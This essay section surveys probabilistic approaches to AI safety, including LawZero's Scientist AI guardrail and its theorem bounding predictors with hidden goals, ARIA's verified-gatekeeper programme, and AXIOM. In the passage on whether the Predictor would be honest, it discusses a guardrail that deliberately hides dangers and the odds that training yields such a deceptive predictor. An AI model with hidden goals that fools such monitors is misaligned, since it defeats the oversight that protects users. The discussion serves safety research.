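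Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, applies Bayesian statistics to models such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights compute the same function. Suppose two solutions fit the data equally well, but as a weight w moves away from its best value, the error grows as w² in the first and as w⁴ in the second. With n training examples, most of the posterior probability lies on settings whose error is below about 1/n. The range of these settings is proportional to 1/√n for the first solution and 1/n^(1/4) for the second. For 10,000 examples these are 1/100 and 1/10, so, other things being equal, the second solution has ten times the posterior probability of the first.

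In 2024 Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and colleagues estimated a quantity of this kind throughout the training of small transformers. Changes in the quantity divided training into stages in which the networks acquired different abilities. The theory describes a Bayesian posterior, but these networks learned by gradient descent, and how far the theory's results apply to them is still an open question.

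John Wentworth and David Lorell's idea of natural latents addresses a problem from MIRI's 2014 agenda. Soares and Fallenstein imagined an AI meant to make diamonds, with "diamond" defined by an arrangement of atoms. If the AI starts describing the world in terms of quantum physics, it has to identify diamonds in the new description. A natural latent is a variable that makes the parts of a system independent once its value is known, and that can still be worked out from the rest when any one part is missing. The bias of a coin is roughly such a variable for two batches of 500 tosses. Once the bias is known, seeing one batch doesn't help predict the other, and either batch alone is usually enough to estimate the bias to within a few percentage points.

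Wentworth and Lorell proved that if two reasoners make the same predictions about the parts, and each has a variable that meets both conditions, then each can calculate the other's variable from their own. If the conditions hold only approximately, the calculation is approximate too. This would let people identify some of an AI's concepts even if the AI learned them by gradient descent. But the theorem does not show that a given network uses such variables, or where to look for them in its weights.

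## Who still tries to build AI on explicit probability?

MIRI gave up on replacing gradient descent in 2020, but other groups still want AI systems that work with explicit probabilities. One of the best funded is LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, founded it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero (LawZero, 2026). The money will help set up a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada, according to Soltys's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

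### The Scientist AI

Bengio believes that training an AI to imitate people and win their approval can give it goals that nobody chose. He wants to build a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and others, originally proposed building this "Scientist AI" from a world model that generates causal theories to explain data and an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions.

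In July 2026 Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, described the design in more detail:

1. Software labels the training data by source. If a website says the Earth is flat, the system records as a fact only that the website said so. Whether the Earth is flat becomes a latent variable. Measurements, program outputs and proofs count as facts directly.
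2. A neural network called the Predictor receives a statement and some context, and returns a probability. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior given the data.
3. A second network, the Explainer, can propose further statements that bear on the question. The Predictor estimates their probabilities too, and the system averages over the possibilities.
4. Ordinary program code decides whether to release the answer.

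The probabilities are explicit, but nobody could draw the model as a graph. Bengio and colleagues define the ideal posterior using a prior over causal models written as programs, with shorter programs more probable. The Predictor only approximates this posterior, without going through the programs, and its answers will never be perfectly consistent with each other. TabPFN, the network for filling in tables, has a similar target, but its makers could generate artificial tables with known answers, and nobody can do this for statements about the real world. The paper specifies what the labelling software and the training objective must achieve but doesn't provide a finished version of either.

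### How it would estimate the chance of harm

An earlier paper by Bengio and others, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), treats harm as a yes-or-no event whose probability depends on which theory of the world is true. Suppose three theories remain after the system has seen the data, and someone proposes an action:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
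|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| B | 25% | 2% | 0.50% |
| C | 5% | 60% | 3.00% |

The Bayesian estimate is the sum of the products, about 3.6%, and most of it comes from the least probable theory. A more cautious rule uses the figure from a theory that is still plausible but predicts a lot of harm, here perhaps C's 60%. This protects people if C is true, but it also blocks many harmless actions.

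The 2026 design compares the chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it withholds it. If the chance is 0.1% when the system stays silent and 0.5% when it answers, answering multiplies the odds of harm by about five, which raises the natural logarithm of the odds by about 1.6. The code withholds the answer if this increase reaches a threshold. People have to set the threshold and define the harm. Bengio and colleagues call defining the harm a very difficult question that they do not resolve.

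LawZero's first planned product is a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. As Be Giant describes it, the Scientist AI would estimate the risk of each action a system like Claude or Gemini is about to take, and block any action that is too risky.

### Would the Predictor be honest?

A guardrail that deliberately hides dangers is useless. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a training process that never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The Predictor may learn to predict what would happen if it gave a certain answer, but training must not favour predictors whose answers lead to particular outcomes. This rules out reinforcement learning based on the results of the Predictor's answers, and even choosing between saved versions by how well they perform after release.

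Their main theorem groups all possible predictors into bands by their distance from the training target. If R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and training can multiply a band's dangerous share by at most C, then the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R.

The proof takes a few lines, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each. The guardrail would have to make 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

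Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not assume independence, but without independence they no longer get the tiny number. A network that fails to recognise one kind of manipulation may make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. They acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly, and suggest searching for dangerous predictors with similar training scores, since finding many would refute the claim that R is small. The theorem covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the Predictor.

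LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for the public, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That claim is too strong for a design without experimental results. An AI trained without feedback from its own actions might be less capable, and the paper leaves that question for future work.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and others, made a broader proposal. Any AI in a critical role would need a mathematical model of the world it acts on, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The AI itself could be an opaque neural network.

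Suppose an AI controls the temperature of a chemical tank. In the world model, the controller halves any deviation from the target each minute, and outside disturbances add at most one degree. The specification requires that the deviation never exceed two degrees. If it is at most two degrees now, it will be at most 2/2 + 1 = 2 degrees a minute later, and so on forever. This proof covers infinitely many situations, which testing could not do.

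A proof can also limit the probability of reaching a dangerous state. Suppose someone finds a score for the states of a system that is never negative, is at least 1 in every dangerous state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. If the score starts at 0.01, the chance of ever reaching a dangerous state is at most 1%. Finding such a score may be very hard, but a neural network can propose one and a small trusted program can check it. The guarantee still holds only in the world model. If the real disturbance can be three degrees, the tank can overheat even though the proof is valid.

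ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, began its Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. It planned to build tools for writing models and proofs, and to pay a team to train AI to use them. In November 2025 it dropped the plan to pay a team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive "by default", and that ARIA would probably have found no team worth choosing.

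Nora Ammann has since succeeded him. Her revised plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, redirects the £18 million meant for AI training to the tools. The programme had also hoped that countries would agree to release powerful AI only through such verified gatekeepers. Ammann thinks timely agreement is now less likely and wants to make society more resilient instead, starting with cybersecurity.

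The tools are supposed to include a common language for many kinds of model, such as graphical models, and a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. People would write and check specifications with help from AI. Ammann presents these as goals for a programme that ends in late 2027, so it is too early to judge them by results. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems.

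This brings the programme closer to proving that a computer chip works correctly, a use of logic that Yudkowsky approved of in 2008. Software is as exact as a chip, so a proof about a firewall needs a much simpler world model than a proof about an AI adviser's effect on society. ARIA has made its task easier but moved away from the original ambition of guaranteeing the safety of a general AI.

### Language models that write the model

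With probabilistic programming languages such as Church, people had to write the programs themselves. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), Lionel Wong, Katherine Collins and colleagues used a language model to write them. Given a story about a sports event, the language model selects relevant variables, such as the athletes' strength and effort, and writes a probabilistic program. A separate inference engine runs the program to answer questions. The combination matched people's judgments better than the same language model did alone, with or without written reasoning. This is evidence about how people think, but it doesn't show that the answers were more accurate.

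In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), Gabriel Grand and colleagues tested a related method on Battleship, a game with a clear winner. In their version, a captain who cannot see the ships may ask yes-or-no questions before firing, and a partner who can see them answers. The language model turns each question into a short program that gives the answer for any board. A separate sampler draws boards that fit what the captain already knows and runs the program on each one. A reliable answer provides one bit of information if half of the boards give "yes", but only 0.47 bits if a tenth do, so the captain should ask the question that splits the boards evenly.

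Writing programs made the partner's answers more accurate by up to 14.7 percentage points. The complete method raised the win rate of Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model, from 8% to 82% against people. Against GPT-5, which played without the method, Llama's win rate rose from 0% to 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. Grand and colleagues also improved success at the guessing game *Guess Who?* by 28 to 42 points.

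This is good evidence that explicit inference can make up for a weaker language model. But Battleship suited explicit inference, because the rules define every possible board and the sampler never had to discover the variables. GPT-5 is also several generations old.

*PoE-World* (2025), by Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues, deals with a world whose rules are unknown. A language model receives a short demonstration of an Atari game and writes many small programs, each predicting one aspect of how objects move. The system multiplies their predictions, giving more weight to programs that fit the demonstration. It could then plan in *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, including levels it had not seen. The language model inferred the rules, but a ready-made tool supplied the list of objects and their positions.

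### Active inference

AXIOM, a game-playing system from the company VERSES, has to find the objects in the picture on its own. It is based on active inference, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which a mind keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings and chooses actions partly to learn more about them. The model learns by minimising "free energy", the variational bound from earlier sections with its sign reversed.

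AXIOM, a model that Conor Heins and colleagues describe in a 2025 paper, uses no neural network or gradient descent. One part of the model groups pixels into objects by position and colour, and another sorts the objects into types. A third keeps a list of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, and a fourth learns when each motion occurs and what earns points. When something happens that no existing component explains, AXIOM adds a new one. From time to time it merges components that do the same job.

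The team designed ten simple games and tested AXIOM on each for 10,000 steps of play. In every game, AXIOM earned about as much reward as two strong neural systems, BBF and DreamerV3, or more, and it often learned faster. It had fewer than two million parameters, while DreamerV3 had about 420 million. In games where the neural systems had learned almost nothing after 10,000 steps, they improved with more practice.

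VERSES made more sweeping claims in its announcement, reporting scores up to 60% better than DreamerV3's with 97% less computation. These figures come from games made of plain coloured shapes on an empty background, which fit AXIOM's assumptions almost perfectly. Like Lake's system for handwritten characters, AXIOM shows how little data a model needs when its designers have chosen the right structure. The paper reports no tests of AXIOM on ordinary Atari games or camera images.

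### The old problems again

Critics object that these designs revive the two problems that held graphical models back: inference takes a lot of computation, and the right variables are hard to find. Supporters reply that neural networks can now solve both.

For inference, Bengio and colleagues rely on the Predictor for quick estimates and on the Explainer to pick out the few statements worth averaging over. Where the approximation may be poor, the system should leave a margin for error or refuse to answer. This plan is reasonable for ordinary questions, but rare dangers are harder to handle. In the example with three theories, a system that sampled ten theories in proportion to their probabilities would miss theory C about 60% of the time and then put the risk at roughly 0.6% instead of 3.6%. A well-trained Explainer would propose C more often because it matters for safety, but it has to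 learn this from data in which such disasters are rare. The right margin also depends on the size of the approximation error, which nobody knows how to bound for a large network. Bengio and colleagues list efficient, calibrated approximation among the problems still to solve.

The reply about variables is stronger. In the Scientist AI, any sentence that is true or false can serve as a variable, so nobody has to list them in advance, and language models have shown that networks can handle an enormous range of sentences. But the network's variable for "this drug is safe" might track whether experts would call the drug safe, rather than whether it is safe. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the intended meaning because that meaning explains more of the data, and they propose checking this with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. They concede that the network could still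 encode beliefs it never expresses in words, which interpretability researchers would have to look for.

In ARIA's programme, AI can propose the variables and people review them. Ammann acknowledges that as machines take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must check carefully. A hidden mistake in either would make every later proof misleading.

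None of these programmes has matched the leading neural systems on a broad shared test. AXIOM won on games its own makers designed, and Grand's method needed a language model to generate the questions. LawZero has yet to show a working Scientist AI and plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027. The published experiment on its research page tests whether existing language models can detect tampering with their activations, and does not test the new design. General models can also use explicit probability when it helps, as reasoning models did by running code in Filbry's experiments with invented proteins. A specialised system will therefore have to outperform a general neural network that writes its own probabilistic programs.
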